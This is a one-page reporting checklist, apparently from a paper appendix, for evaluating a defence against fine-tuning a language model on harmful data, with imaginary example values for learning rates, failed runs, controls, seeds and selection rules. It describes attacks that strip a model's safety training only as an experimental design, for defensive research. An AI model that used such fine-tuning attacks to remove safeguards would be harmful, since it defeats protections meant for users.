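The following table fits on one page of an appendix. Its examples describe an imaginary test of a defence. The row for failed runs is the easiest to leave out, but *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) advises researchers to report both what worked and what didn't.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range and its reason | Learning rates, steps, schedule and batch size, and why the range ends where it does | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ in half-decades; 100 and 1,000 steps; linear decay; batch size 16. The task is barely learned at the low end, and capability collapses at the high end |
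| Trials per method | Every run, including pilots and abandoned searches | 20 for each model, plus 6 pilots for the defended one |
| Failed runs | Crashes, gibberish and early stops, with their settings | Both undefended runs at 10⁻³ and 1,000 steps produced gibberish |
| All points | Safety, capability and task scores for each run and checkpoint | One data file, with every run plotted |
| Controls | Benign data, an undefended model and a positive control | Benign answers matched for length; the same harmful data on the undefended model |
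| Capability measure | The test, the starting point for comparison and the limit | IFEval, compared with the original undefended model; limit of 10% |
| Seeds | Number per setting, and what the error bars cover | Two per setting; intervals from resampling whole runs |
| Selection rule | How the team chose the main result, when it fixed the rule and how it retested the choice | Most harmful setting within the limit, fixed before training; retested with three new seeds and 500 new prompts |
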